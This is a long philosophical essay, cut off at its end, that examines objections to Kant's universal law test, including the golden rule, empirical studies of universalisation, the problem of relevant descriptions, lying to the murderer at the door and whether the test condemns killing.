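Schopenhauer thought that Kant's formula was only an obscure way of saying "Do not do to another what you are unwilling should be done to yourself." Kant had considered this rule in a footnote at 4:430, where he called it trivial and gave three reasons it could not replace his own principle. The rule contains no duties to oneself. It gives no basis for duties of love, because many people would gladly go without others' help if they were excused from helping others. And a criminal could use it to argue with the judge who sentences him, since the judge would not want to go to prison either.

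Kleingeld says the golden rule and Kant's test differ in the standard they use. To apply the golden rule, I consult my preferences about how others treat me, so a masochist or a misanthrope may reach a different result from other people. To apply Kant's test, I check for a contradiction instead, so the result should be the same whoever applies it.

The man in Kant's second complaint, who would gladly go without help, is Alexander's tycoon. Kant evidently knew about such people and thought that they escape the golden rule but not the universal law test. The test can rule out the tycoon's maxim only if, as step 5 claims, a finite rational being wills the availability of help, whatever he would gladly agree to. If that claim fails, the test gives the same result as the golden rule in this case, and Schopenhauer is right about it.

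### Self-defeating or merely bad

In his essay, Alexander mainly tries to draw the line that Mill missed, between acts that would be horrible if everyone did them and acts that would be self-defeating. He says that Kant objects to the self-defeating ones. His first example is Kant's own case of a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Lying to him is self-defeating because if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop asking, and the lie would no longer protect anybody. But Alexander remarks that a world in which murderers don't bother to ask would hardly be terrible.

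Alexander then gives an example with higher stakes. A prisoner's captors want to kill his general. If he shows them her headquarters, they will bomb only that building, and if he refuses, they will destroy the whole capital with a nuclear weapon. The prisoner points to an empty warehouse, and both the general and the city survive. If captors knew that prisoners always lied about this, they would not ask, and they would destroy the city. Alexander concludes that Kant is telling us not to undermine bargains that leave both sides better off.

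This conclusion reintroduces consequences. The lie is self-defeating in both stories, and the second case seems more serious only because many more people would die. The number of deaths is irrelevant to Kant's test, so the lie to the murderer fails it just as clearly.

The murderer case is therefore a good reply to Mill, because the lie fails the test even though little harm would result if everyone told it. The case does less to recommend Kant's test, because most people think the lie is justified and would think better of the test if consequences had some influence on it.

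### How people answer the question

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues looked for something like Kant's test in the judgements of adults and children. They used what they call threshold problems, in which an act is harmless if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do.

In the main story, twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook. In one version, none of the others is interested, while in another, they would all like to use it but have decided not to because they are worried about the fish. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so his using it would do no harm.

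Levine and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of 608. When John's neighbours were not interested in using the hook, 76% of participants found his act acceptable, compared with 44% when they were. The number of would-be users affected judgements even though it had no effect on the lake. To check that participants were not just copying the neighbours' restraint, the team ran a second experiment with 250 people. This time all the neighbours were interested, but only some participants read that the hook could destroy the fish. Of these, 51% accepted John's act, compared with 93% of those who read that it could not.

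The team's explanation is that people compare two imagined worlds. Let U(n) be everyone's total welfare when n people use the hook, and let *i* be the number who would use it if they felt free to. The probability that someone finds the act acceptable is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(i)) + β))

where τ measures how strongly the difference in welfare affects the judgement and β is a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. The words "felt free to" matter. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but everyone already feels free to become one, and most people have no wish to.

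In a third experiment, John now runs a tour boat on the lake, and a new motor oil would raise both his profits and the fishermen's. If too many people used it, the fish would die, but John's business doesn't depend on fish, so universal use would not defeat his purpose. Participants still judged him much as they had judged the fisherman. 71% accepted his act when the others were not interested in the oil, and 42% when they were. In a separate group, 90% thought that John would be no less likely to achieve his goal if everyone used the oil, but only 14% thought that the fishermen would be no worse off. The participants who universalised were apparently considering everyone's welfare, as Mill accused Kant of doing.

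Not everyone reasoned in this way. When 350 people judged the fishing story at six levels of interest, 55% always approved of John's act, 18% always disapproved, and only 27% varied their answers as the model predicts. The team also excluded many participants for failing control questions (394 of 1,000 in the first hook experiment), so the percentages describe fairly careful readers. Children aged four to eleven judged a similar story about a boy who wants a stone from a path for his collection. They were more likely to approve if no other child wanted one, but about four in five of those who heard both versions gave the same answer to each.

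Later studies have asked about queues instead of fishing. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad and colleagues treat universalisation as a way of asking whether someone is claiming a privilege that they could not grant to everyone, which sounds closer to Kant. They asked about jumping the queue at a delicatessen, a bathroom and an airport. Le Pargneux (2025) reports in *Contractualist Moral Cognition* that acceptability had its strongest negative correlation with participants' answers about what would follow if people could always jump the queue in this way, which is again a measure of overall consequences.

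In *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), 49 people watched animated characters leave a queue for water on 39 maps and judged whether this was acceptable. The researchers did not tell them what would happen if everyone acted alike. They then simulated what would happen if every character felt free to leave the queue. They predicted the average judgements best by combining this result with the actual effects of one character's leaving (a correlation of 0.89, against 0.84 without the simulated result). The simulated result helped to predict the judgements of 64% of participants. The researchers tried scoring the simulated world by total welfare, harm and inequality, and the first worked best. They did not test whether universal queue-jumping would defeat the queue-jumper's own purpose.

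Economists also use the idea. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) applies it to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. This research builds on a model by Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, in which a person gives some weight to the payoff he would receive if everyone acted as he does. This version fits Schopenhauer's reading of Kant's test as an appeal to self-interest.

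These experiments cannot show how people *ought* to reason, so they do not refute the test. But they cast doubt on Kant's claim that ordinary people already use it, because the people who do ask "What if everyone felt free to do that?" seem mostly concerned with how good the consequences would be.

### One act under four principles

The lake example also helps to compare Kant's test with the principles that people confuse with it. Suppose a fisherman and a tour operator each put the new oil in their boats, one to earn more from fishing and the other to earn more from tours. Each knows that almost nobody else will use it.

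On the practical reading of Kant's test, the fisherman's maxim fails because there would be no fish to sell if everyone acted on it. The tour operator's maxim would not defeat its own purpose in this way. It might still produce a contradiction in the will if he could one day need the fish. But on Kleingeld's account, he necessarily wills a general ability to pursue his ends rather than any particular means. Losing the fish in one lake hardly removes that ability, so his maxim probably passes.

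The golden rule permits both acts. One or two boats using the oil don't affect anyone else, so neither man is treating others in a way he would object to.

The generalisation argument comes from the American philosopher Marcus Singer, who set it out in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961). Singer argues that if the consequences of everyone's doing something would be undesirable, nobody ought to do it without a special justification. He makes an exception where it would be equally undesirable for *nobody* to do it, so the argument doesn't condemn the dentists. The exception doesn't cover the boats, because nobody suffers if they all keep their old oil. By this argument, both men act wrongly, whatever their purposes, and neither can justify his act by pointing out that others will hold back.

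Rule consequentialists ask which rules would have the best results if people generally accepted them. If the lake can tolerate a few users, the best rule may be to use the oil only while few others do, and then both men are allowed to go ahead. If people would abuse such a flexible rule, a complete ban may be better, and then both must stop.

| Principle | What to ask | Fisherman | Tour operator |
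|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's test (practical reading) | Can I will my maxim together with its universal law? | Wrong | Probably permissible |
| Golden rule | Would I object if others did this to me? | Permissible | Permissible |
| Generalisation argument | Would it be bad if everyone did this? | Wrong | Wrong |
| Rule consequentialism | Which general rule would have the best results? | Depends on the best rule | Depends on the best rule |

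Only Kant's test gives different verdicts on the two men, which is good evidence that it is not a disguised form of the other principles. But it is hard to see why the tour operator should be judged less harshly when the danger to the lake is the same.

Some philosophers have argued that Kant's principle still leads to consequentialism. Tomasik, in *Interpreting the Categorical Imperative*, follows R. M. Hare in pointing out that someone who always chooses the act with the best expected consequences would be glad for everyone to do the same. If so, consequentialism may be compatible with the test. But a maxim can pass the test without being the principle behind it, as the maxim of eating unwanted cake does.

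Derek Parfit went further and held, as Le Pargneux explains, that the best version of Kant's view tells everyone to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws, and that these are the principles that would make things go best. He reached this result by changing Kant's question. Kant asks whether the tour operator can will his own maxim as a law, which he probably can. Parfit's version requires that the fishermen be able to will it too, and they have a strong reason to refuse.

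## Is the test too indeterminate to settle anything?

Even if Kant's test is not about consequences, it may not tell us anything. Some critics call it empty because it yields a contradiction only if we already assume that some institution, such as property, ought to exist. Others say that anyone can get the verdict they want by rewording their maxim.

### A world without deposits

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:27), Kant imagines a man whose maxim is to increase his wealth by every safe means. Someone has left money with him for safekeeping and died without leaving any record of it. Kant asks whether there could be a law that everyone may deny a deposit that nobody can prove. He answers that such a law would destroy itself, because nobody would make deposits.

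In an 1803 essay on natural law, G. W. F. Hegel objected that a world without deposits differs from a world with them but contains no contradiction. He thought Kant was taking property for granted. The interesting question for Hegel was why there should be property at all, which Kant does not discuss.

Korsgaard answers Hegel on both the logical and the practical readings of "contradiction". On the logical reading, the contradiction is like the one in the false promise, because people would be exploiting deposits in a world that has none. She thinks the practical reading gives a better answer. The man's plan to get rich from a deposit commits him to wanting deposits to exist, so Kant doesn't need to assume that everybody wants the institution.

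Kant's imagined law works like a law of nature, so it would already have been in force when the owner was deciding where to leave his money, and he would have kept it at home. This answers the objection that the man already has the money and has no reason to care whether anyone makes a deposit again.

Korsgaard's answer shows that the test is not empty, but it leaves Hegel's question open. Suppose a woman keeps a deposit because she wants to abolish private property and hopes people will stop trusting one another with valuables. If everyone did the same, she would get what she wanted. Her maxim therefore does not defeat its own purpose on the practical reading, even though she has kept a dead man's money just as Kant's man did. It might still fail on the logical reading, because deposits could not exist under her law, but that is an odd objection to someone who wants them to disappear.

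F. H. Bradley, a British follower of Hegel, made the reverse objection, that the test forbids too much. If stealing is contradictory because universal theft would abolish property, then "succour the poor" is contradictory too, because it presupposes poverty and would abolish it if everyone acted on it. Loving your enemies fails in the same way, because if everyone did it there would soon be no enemies to love. Bradley concluded that, by this standard, any duty to get rid of something is immoral.

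On the logical reading, Korsgaard replies that Bradley has misstated the maxim, which is to help those who need help. People can hold this policy in a world where nobody needs help, though they would have no occasion to act on it. On the practical reading, the purpose of helping the poor is to relieve their poverty, and a world without poverty achieves this purpose better.

The practical reply is more illuminating because it explains how charity differs from theft. A thief needs the institution of property to continue, but a charitable person doesn't need poverty to continue. That difference depends on why the person gives, however. Someone who gives to be admired for exceptional generosity does need there to be poor people, and also needs his neighbours to be less generous than he is. If they all gave for the same reason, nobody would admire him, so his maxim fails. That may be a fair verdict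 on his maxim, but few of us would say he should stop giving.

### The Babyeaters

One version of the emptiness objection that circulates online concerns values rather than institutions. It uses the Babyeaters, fictional aliens who believe eating their young is good. A Babyeater applying Kant's test is delighted to imagine everyone eating their young and goes ahead, while a human is horrified by the same world and refrains. The objector concludes that the test only reflects the values people already hold, and that Kant makes it look universal by assuming everyone's values are alike.

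The argument confuses what someone can will with what he would like. Olson (2026) warns against this confusion over the words "can will" in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*. Neither the Babyeater's delight nor the human's horror shows whether the Babyeater's maxim is consistent.

But the Babyeater's maxim may pass even when the Babyeater applies the test correctly. Suppose an adult eats most of its young each year to keep up its ancestors' custom. Enough of the young survive to continue the species, and the adult is too old to be eaten. A universal law of baby-eating would not defeat the adult's purpose, and it is hard to find anything else the adult necessarily wills that the law would defeat.

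Some of Kant's defenders in these discussions accept that the Babyeater and the human both act morally by their own values, and say that the test is useful within groups that share values. That reply gives up Kant's claim that the moral law holds for every rational being. Others say that Kant never meant the test to combine different people's preferences, only to tell each person how to act consistently with the autonomy of the will. They are right about Kant's aim, but this doesn't show that baby-eating fails the test.

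A better reply is that the Formula of Humanity forbids baby-eating whatever the eater prefers, at least if the young already count as rational beings. But this formula is different from the universal law test. Unless the two are equivalent, which is doubtful, anyone who gives this reply concedes that universal law alone does not condemn the Babyeaters.

The test can still condemn some Babyeaters. One might believe that food will run out unless families eat most of their young, and want all the others to do so while it secretly raises its own. If every family hid its young, there would not be enough food for them, so this maxim defeats itself. The test therefore rules out cheating on the custom, but it gives little guidance on whether the custom is wrong when everyone follows it.

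### Which description counts?

The complaint about rewording is more damaging. Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, called Kant's rule about maxims useless unless we first settle which descriptions of an action are relevant. She thought Kant's convictions about lying were so intense that he never considered that the relevant description might be "a lie in such-and-such circumstances" rather than just "a lie". She similarly complained that Mill did not consider other ways of describing murder and theft.

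Any act fits many descriptions, but a maxim that included all of them would apply to only one act, so making it a universal law would change nothing.

Anscombe's remarks about a grocer's bill suggest that we should probably not expect a complete rule about which circumstances belong in a maxim. If I order potatoes and the grocer delivers them with a bill, I normally owe him money. But exceptional circumstances can always change that, and Anscombe thinks that no theory can provide for them all, because someone can always imagine a further circumstance that changes whether I owe it. Philosophers now call this difficulty the problem of relevant descriptions, and Schumski (2017) was still discussing it almost sixty years after Anscombe's remarks.

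An extreme example comes from an online argument about Kant, in which a user named nshepperd asked what was wrong with the rule "if I am nshepperd, rob; otherwise do nothing". Everyone can follow this rule, all but one of them by doing nothing. Stated as a maxim, it becomes "if I am nshepperd, I will rob people to get money". If everyone adopted this maxim, there would be only one such robber, property would be about as safe as it is now, and he would keep what he took, so making the maxim a universal law would not defeat his purpose.

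One reply in the discussion was that a law may treat classes of people differently but may not make an exception for an individual. There are special laws for children and for convicted robbers, just as there are different laws of physics for charged and uncharged particles. But no law of physics applies only to electron number 34568239. The members of a class share properties that might justify treating them differently from other people.

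Forschler, in *From Supervenience to “Universal Law”*, explains that R. M. Hare held that moral judgements may depend only on properties describable in universal terms, without essential reference to individuals.

But banning names from maxims is not enough, because a list of ordinary properties can also pick out one person. Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, gives the example of murdering all men who play the piano loudly at night in third-storey, south-facing flats, are 181.223904 cm tall, weigh 77.5322 kg and trained as accountants. This maxim names nobody but probably applies to only one man. We could add a rule about which properties are allowed, but then a sceptic will say that the added rule determines the result, rather than Kant's test.

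### The principle someone really acts on

Kantians usually answer that people cannot choose their maxims to suit the test, because a maxim is the principle someone is really acting on, whether or not he admits it. Onora O'Neill counts only the underlying intention behind an act as a maxim, not the specific intentions that serve it.

One way to find the underlying intention is to ask what would have changed the person's mind. If nshepperd had been born with another name, he would presumably still have wanted to rob people, so his name is not part of his reason. Pruss points out that the pianist's height and weight have no bearing on the reasons for killing him, and doubts that any sane person could have a maxim that included them.

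Korsgaard makes a related point about an example of Paul Dietrichson's, in which a mother resolves to kill any baby of hers that weighs less than six pounds. Korsgaard says this is not yet a proper maxim because it leaves out the mother's reason, and low birth weight is not by itself recognisable as a reason for killing a child. The test is meant to show whether a reason is sufficient, so the maxim has to include one.

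Forschler is not convinced by O'Neill's distinction. He thinks it is arbitrary to call only some intentions maxims, since one intention may underlie another and also rest on a third. We can also suppose that somebody holds a peculiar principle as his most basic one. For example, nshepperd might sincerely believe that his name entitles him to other people's money. A Kantian must then say that a name cannot be a reason to rob anyone, which is surely true, but the universal law test did not establish it.

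The Kantian answer still deals with most tailored maxims. We can see without any moral insight that the pianist's exact weight does not explain why his neighbour wants him dead. Cases are harder when a convenient detail does explain the act. A swindler who cheats only people who cannot check his story chooses them for that reason, not to make his maxim pass the test.

### Wrong maxims that pass

A wrong maxim that passes the test is a *false positive*, and an innocent maxim that fails it is a *false negative*. Forschler thinks that Kant's test is bound to produce false positives, because Kant confused a principle that *applies to* everyone with a principle that everyone *practises*. If W means "I will that" and Mx means "x follows maxim M", the difference is:

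- **Applies to all:** (x) W Mx
- **Practised by all:** W (x) Mx

According to Forschler, Kant argues that we need a principle that applies to all but then tests for one that all could practise. A principle applies to all if I can will that any possible agent follow it in any possible situation, whatever other people are doing. A principle passes Kant's test if I can will just one world in which everyone follows it together.

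Forschler's clearest example, which he takes from Russell Hardin, is the maxim of driving on the left to arrive safely. If everyone drove on the left, everyone would arrive safely, so the maxim passes. But a person who acts on it in France will cause an accident. Similarly, a maxim of never using violence would bring peace if everyone followed it, but it may lead to disaster if only some people do.

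When Forschler presented such cases to Kantians, some replied that nobody would adopt maxims that stupid. He answers that sensible people follow local driving conventions, and that their common sense is therefore stricter than Kant's test.

A Kantian might try adding the circumstances, so that the maxim is to drive on the left where other people drive on the right. No such place could exist if everyone acted on this maxim. But Korsgaard's reply to Bradley allows a law to make its own circumstances disappear, as universal charity would, provided that the agent's purpose is still achieved. The driver would still achieve his purpose of arriving safely, so the loss of those circumstances doesn't show that his maxim fails the test.

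A more promising explanation is that the driver breaks a hypothetical imperative. In France, driving on the left is not a means of arriving safely, so someone who wants to arrive safely has no reason to do it. This shows that he is foolish but does not explain why he wrongs the people he endangers.

In a nastier example from Forschler, a man rolls six dice each morning. If they all show sixes, which will happen about once in 128 years, he kills one person that day, provided that he expects some personal advantage from it. If everyone had this maxim, life would be more dangerous, but the man could still achieve most of his purposes. O'Neill might answer that the dice determine only when he kills, not why, so his real maxim is to kill for advantage. In reply to a similar objection, Forschler says that many people do act on maxims of this general form when they do things that cause small, scattered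 or merely probable harms to the environment.

He therefore wants to ask how likely a universal law would be to frustrate our ends, not just whether it would make them impossible. He argues that Kant's own example needs this change, because a lender in a world of false promises might be stupid enough to believe one. His point is reasonable, but the change would make contradiction a matter of degree, and it is not obvious how much extra risk a maxim may impose before it fails.

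### Innocent maxims that fail

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh 2022) mentions a supposed false negative. A man wants to marry a man in order to spend his life with him, and critics worry that his maxim fails because human reproduction would stop if all men did this. Kantians often reply that his maxim is really to marry the man he loves, which can be a universal law. But even the original maxim does not defeat its own purpose, because the two men could still spend their lives together. Any problem would arise at step 4, since the couple might one day need help from a younger generation that did not exist.

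Other false negatives are harder to explain away. Suppose someone plays tennis at ten on Sunday mornings because the courts are empty then. If everyone did this, the courts would be full and the maxim would defeat its own purpose, even though it is harmless.

Forschler reports that Korsgaard thinks the test makes us add the qualifications that common sense already assumes in such cases. The player's maxim is to play when the courts are quiet and otherwise to find another time, and everyone can act on that. Forschler agrees and holds that the test produces no false negatives if people use it properly. But he says that adding qualifications cannot remove false positives, because we have no reason to qualify a maxim that already passes.

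The American philosopher Barbara Herman objects that the same method would rescue free riders. A fare dodger could say that he travels without a ticket only as long as enough other people pay. He and the tennis player both depend on other people behaving differently, and both have included this condition in their maxims. If only the fare dodger is doing wrong, the form of his maxim does not explain why.

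Herman's own solution, in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993), is that people grow up learning what she calls rules of moral salience. These tell them which features of a situation need moral attention, such as that an act would injure or deceive someone. The fare dodger should notice that he is taking a service that others are paying for, while the tennis player has nothing similar to notice. People then apply the test to maxims that already mention any morally relevant features.

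This is a plausible account of how decent people decide what to do, but it means they need a good deal of moral knowledge before they start. A person brought up among slave owners may have learnt to notice a slave's price and overlook his suffering. Herman answers that we can criticise rules of salience as well, because they are supposed to express respect for persons as ends in themselves. That gives us a standard, but it comes from the Formula of Humanity.

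### The murderer at the door

Kant's example of the murderer who comes to your door looking for your friend shows how much can depend on how an action is described. In a late essay, Kant says you must not lie to the murderer. He adds that if you say your friend is out, and your friend has in fact slipped out and the murderer meets and kills him in the street, you may be legally responsible for his death.

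Korsgaard (1986) argues in *The Right to Lie* that Kant's test permits lying to the murderer at the door. A murderer who expects an honest answer presumably hides his intentions, so he thinks that you don't know who he is. Even if he knows that everyone lies to murderers, he won't expect you to lie, because he believes that you take him for an ordinary caller. The lie therefore works even when everyone tells it. But if everyone lied to murderers and he said that he was one, he would expect the lie and it would fail. Korsgaard thinks that you should then refuse to answer.

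Pruss replies that she has changed the maxim. If the law is that everyone lies to murderers, the murderer, who knows he is one, can infer that you will lie to him. The lie succeeds only if the law is that everyone lies to people they *believe* to be murderers. Pruss argues that maxims are normally about the facts, not the agent's beliefs. A person who wants to learn from the wise wants to learn from people who *are* wise. Someone who wants to help a philanthropist fund good scientists should warn her about quacks, not just help her fund whomever she believes to be good.

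| Maxim, with the purpose of saving the friend | What the murderer can work out | Result on the practical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lie to murderers who announce themselves | You know what he is, so you will lie | Fails |
| Lie to anyone who is a murderer (Pruss) | He is a murderer, so you will lie | Fails |
| Lie to anyone you believe to be a murderer, when he thinks you do not know (Korsgaard) | Nothing, because he thinks you trust him | Passes |

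Pruss is probably right about what people value, but his universal law is strange, because under it people lie even to murderers they take for postmen. He accepts this, and explains that people in the imagined world are obeying a law of nature rather than acting on a maxim. But Kant's test asks us to imagine everyone acting for the same purpose, and nobody can lie to a caller to save a friend from murder unless they suspect that the caller is a murderer. Korsgaard's version therefore seems closer to a maxim that a person could follow.

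However, her reasoning has an awkward consequence. She says the murderer's own deception has put him in a morally unprotected position, but the lie passes the test only because he does not know what situation he is in, and innocent people can be equally ignorant. A doctor might, for example, borrow money from patients who have no heirs and don't realise they are dying, falsely promising to repay it next year. Even if all doctors did this and everybody knew it, a patient who thought he was healthy would have little reason to refuse, especially if doctors also borrowed from healthy patients and repaid them. The doctor's maxim is despicable, but it seems to pass the test for the same reason as the lie to the murderer.

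Korsgaard thinks that the Formula of Humanity condemns both lies, as it does *every* lie, because a person cannot agree to a deception without knowing about it, and once he knows, it no longer deceives him. She concludes that the two formulas disagree about lying to the murderer, and that we need special principles for dealing with evil people. Such principles would allow us to lie to the murderer while condemning the doctor's lie, but the universal law test alone does not distinguish the two lies.

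### When a bad maxim produces a good act

Even if we could always identify a person's real maxim, we might not know whether he acted rightly. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, describes an egoist whose maxim is to do whatever is best for himself. He keeps his promises and pays his debts to protect his reputation, and he saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. If his maxim fails Kant's test, it seems to follow that he is wrong to pay his debts. Parfit agrees that these acts have no moral worth but denies that they are contrary to duty. He recommends that Kantians stop applying the test to general policies, since people can act rightly or wrongly on the same policy.

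*Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered* (Hoesch and Sticker 2021) distinguishes several versions of this objection. One version is easy to answer if, as Thomas Pogge and Sven Nyholm believe, the test evaluates maxims and does not directly evaluate acts. On that view, the egoist has a bad maxim but does nothing wrong when he pays what he owes.

Parfit expected this answer and gave a more innocent example, in which the egoist puts on warmer clothes or takes some medicine. Parfit sees nothing wrong even in the *way* the egoist acts here. Hoesch and Sticker disagree, because the egoist would still take the medicine for his cold if he were told that a dying person needed it. They also mention Herman's example of a reformed gangster who feels remorse both for what he did and for what he would readily have done to people.

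These examples are good evidence that policies matter, and that Parfit would lose something by ignoring them. But they also raise a more serious version of his objection: we can learn nothing about the act from a verdict on its maxim. The egoist who learns that his maxim fails still needs to know whether to pay his debts. Hoesch and Sticker favour what they call the Any-Permissible-Maxim Reading. Roughly, an act is permissible if someone *could* do it on a permissible maxim, whatever the agent's own maxim is. The egoist may pay his debts because an honest person could pay them on a permissible maxim.

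This is a sensible answer to Parfit, but it makes tailored maxims harder to exclude. The Kantian defence against nshepperd was that we must test the principle he really acts on, but on this reading the permissible maxim need not be anyone's real principle. Parfit used a tailored maxim in *On What Matters* (2011), where he imagined stealing a wallet from a woman dressed in white who is eating strawberries while reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. The maxim of stealing in exactly those circumstances could be a universal law, because hardly anyone will ever have the chance to act on it. Hoesch and Sticker argue that a modified version of their reading avoids this objection. But any modification will need to discount details such as the strawberries, and Anscombe asked how we decide which details to discount.

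Because an action can be described in many ways, it is also hard to derive duties to do something from the test. *The Problem with Using a Maxim Permissibility Test to Derive Obligations* considers someone who is deciding whether to help at a soup kitchen. She might resolve to help sometimes, at weekends, when the kitchen is short of staff, or when a friend can come too. If all these maxims pass the test, none of them is obligatory.

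Herman argues that because we may not adopt a maxim of never helping others, we have a duty to adopt one of sometimes helping them. But a person can adopt neither. The maxim of driving into pedestrians is wrong for everyone at all times, yet it would be absurd to conclude that Neanderthals had a duty to adopt a maxim about cars. This is a good objection to deriving positive duties from the test alone. It does not affect prohibitions, since people can obey a rule against false promises without adopting any further maxim.

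### What a computer needs to be told

Attempts to formalise the test show how much information it needs. Singh added the test to a logic of obligation and applied it using Isabelle, a program that helps to find and check proofs. Users must enter the circumstances, act and goal, along with background facts. To prove that lying is wrong, for example, Singh had to define lying and assume that nobody believes a statement if everyone lies about it. The system permitted Korsgaard's lie to the murderer, but only because the assumptions Singh had entered were too weak to prove that it was wrong. Singh acknowledges that a man called John Doe could pass the test by making his name one of the circumstances, and says that future work must find a way to identify which circumstances are relevant. Olson's later logic leaves circumstances out of maxims to prevent this kind of tailoring, but users can still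 choose how to describe the act. Olson admits that the logic might permit a murder if someone described it as destroying a collection of cells.

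## Does the test show that killing people is always wrong?

Olson's imaginary murderer passes the test by describing his act in a misleading way. But murder is a hard case even when the murderer describes it honestly, and Kant gives little guidance on it. In *Murder and Mayhem*, Herman (1989) recalls being startled to notice that Kant discusses lying, deception and the refusal to help, but says almost nothing about violence apart from suicide.

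The test judges the maxim behind a killing, so it could not show that *every* killing is wrong. Suppose a woman's maxim is to kill an attacker to save her own life if nothing else will stop him. If everyone acted on this maxim, she could still defend herself, and fewer people might attack her. Maxims such as killing a rival to get his job, or killing an enemy out of hatred, are more difficult for the test. Hardly anyone doubts that these are wrong, so if they pass, the test is flawed.

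### Natural and conventional actions

Korsgaard calls promising a *conventional action* because it depends on a practice that universal abuse would destroy. Killing is a *natural action*, which depends only on the laws of nature, so it would still be possible if everyone did it.

Paul Dietrichson raised the problem with his example of the mother who kills underweight babies. Korsgaard found that the mother's maxim lacked a reason, but the maxim still passes the test when one is added. In Korsgaard's version, the mother kills babies who cry at night more than average so that she can get enough sleep. A world in which every mother does this is conceivable and, as Korsgaard says, it could even happen in ours.

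The universal law would not defeat the mother's purpose either, since she would get her sleep. The law would already have been in force when she was a baby, so her own mother might have killed her, but if she was a quiet baby, she was in no danger from it. It would be absurd if the wrongness of killing her child depended on how much she cried as a baby.

Dietrichson's solution was that the maxim produces a contradiction in the will. Korsgaard replies that this puts murder in the wrong class of duties. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant separates duties of justice, which other people may enforce, by force if necessary, from duties of virtue, which they may not. Duties of virtue can't be enforced because they concern the ends a person holds, and no law can make anyone hold an end. A mother who kills her baby fails to value it as she should, but she also commits an injustice, so we may use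 force to stop her. Korsgaard thinks we need a contradiction in conception to identify this kind of wrong.

Korsgaard's claim is open to question, because the *Metaphysics of Morals* derives duties of justice from a separate principle, which requires our actions to be consistent with everyone's outward freedom. She acknowledges this, but answers that the *Groundwork* treats violations of people's rights as wrong in the same way as false promises, and that if any maxims produce contradictions in conception, maxims of violating rights should. On her view, the test must therefore show both that murder is wrong and that it is the kind of wrong we may use force to prevent.

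### The murdered rival

Korsgaard tries to find the contradiction in an example that she admits is silly. You are second in line for a job and are thinking of murdering the candidate ahead of you. His death is only a means to getting the job, and if killing rivals were a universal law, you would not keep the job for long, because anyone else who wanted it would kill you. The law would not defeat your purpose if you simply wanted him dead.

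Korsgaard argues that staying alive is not a second purpose added to the maxim in this case, since nobody can have a job without being alive. If it were, her argument would be undermined, because the test would give different results for people with different desires.

Korsgaard generalises the argument using a point from Mill, who had ridiculed Kant's test. Mill argues in *Utilitarianism* that security is unlike other goods because without it, anyone who was stronger for the moment could take everything from us, and only immediate pleasure would be worth having. Korsgaard infers that to want something is to want to be secure in possessing it. A thief, for example, wants to make something his own, which he could not do if everyone took what they wanted. People who use violence to get things are usually counting on security that universal violence would destroy.

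Korsgaard's second argument is that violence often depends on social arrangements even though killing does not. If everyone cheated in an entrance examination, the college would drop it and choose its students some other way. Similarly, murdering the best candidate gets you the job only if the employer then offers it to the runner-up. If murder were the standard way of getting a job, employers might keep the names of candidates secret, and people might even hide what jobs they had.

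These are reasonable arguments against the job applicant, but how far they extend is less clear. Kleingeld (2018), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, doubts that secure possession is always part of a murderer's purpose. Someone who kills a stranger for a ticket to tonight's concert only needs to stay alive until the concert ends. Even the job applicant might keep his job in a world of murderous applicants if he were lucky or had good bodyguards. The universal law makes his success unlikely but not impossible, so the test again needs a threshold for how much risk amounts to a contradiction.

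Wilson (2018), in *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics*, makes a more basic objection. On Korsgaard's account, a murderer takes advantage of other people's restraint, much as a false promiser takes advantage of their honesty. Wilson accepts that this may explain what is wrong with false promises but thinks it misrepresents what is wrong with killing. The objection is hard to reject. If you murder a rival for a job, your main offence is surely not unfairness to the other applicants who refrained from killing him.

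Korsgaard admits that her solution doesn't work for killing out of revenge or hatred. An avenger wants his enemy dead rather than to possess something, so he has achieved his purpose once the enemy dies, whatever other avengers do next. Korsgaard rejects the reply that he also wants to get away with it, because that is a separate end and not a condition of getting revenge. If the argument relied on it, a vengeful killer who was willing to die for his revenge would do nothing wrong.

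She doesn't blame Kant for this gap. His model of wrongdoing is the selfish person who makes an exception for himself, and she points out that most people are tempted by selfishness much more often than by violent crime. This defence is generous, because revenge and hatred are familiar motives for murder, and we would expect the supreme principle of morality to cover them.

### Raskolnikov's maxim

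Some killers want to benefit other people. In Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, a student argues that it would be right to kill a cruel old pawnbroker. He says her death would protect her customers and her sister, and her money could help the poor instead of paying a monastery to pray for her. Raskolnikov, the main character, later murders her.

The maxim of killing harmful people to prevent harm seems to pass the practical version of the test, because killing them would still work even if everyone did it. Korsgaard, in *Mill, Kant, Griffiths, and Williams on Raskolnikov's Crime* (2021), discusses an answer by Griffiths, another contributor to the debate, who looks for a broader purpose behind the maxim. The killer wants to prevent harm in order to make people happier. But if people were free to kill anyone they considered harmful, everyone would live in fear of being next, and people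 would not be happier.

Korsgaard observes that this is very close to Mill's defence of individual rights as a protection for our security. She adds that Bernard Williams, who was not a utilitarian, also based obligation on what people need to be able to rely on, which includes not being killed. The Kantian version differs from Mill's in that it counts insecurity against the killer only if he is trying to make people happy. This is a weakness, because the argument would not count against a man who thought that harmful people deserved to die and didn't care whether anyone was happier afterwards.

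Korsgaard's own objection resembles Wilson's. She says Griffiths explains why a principle that would make everyone insecure is an offence against everyone, including the old woman, but not why killing her wrongs *her* in a way that it does not wrong the rest of us.

### May we sometimes kill?

If murder produces no contradiction in conception, perhaps we should accept Dietrichson's suggestion that it produces a contradiction in the will. Herman shows why this looks dangerous. Her test case is convenience killing, the maxim of killing whenever that is necessary to get what I want. As Kleingeld reconstructs it, the problem arises like this:

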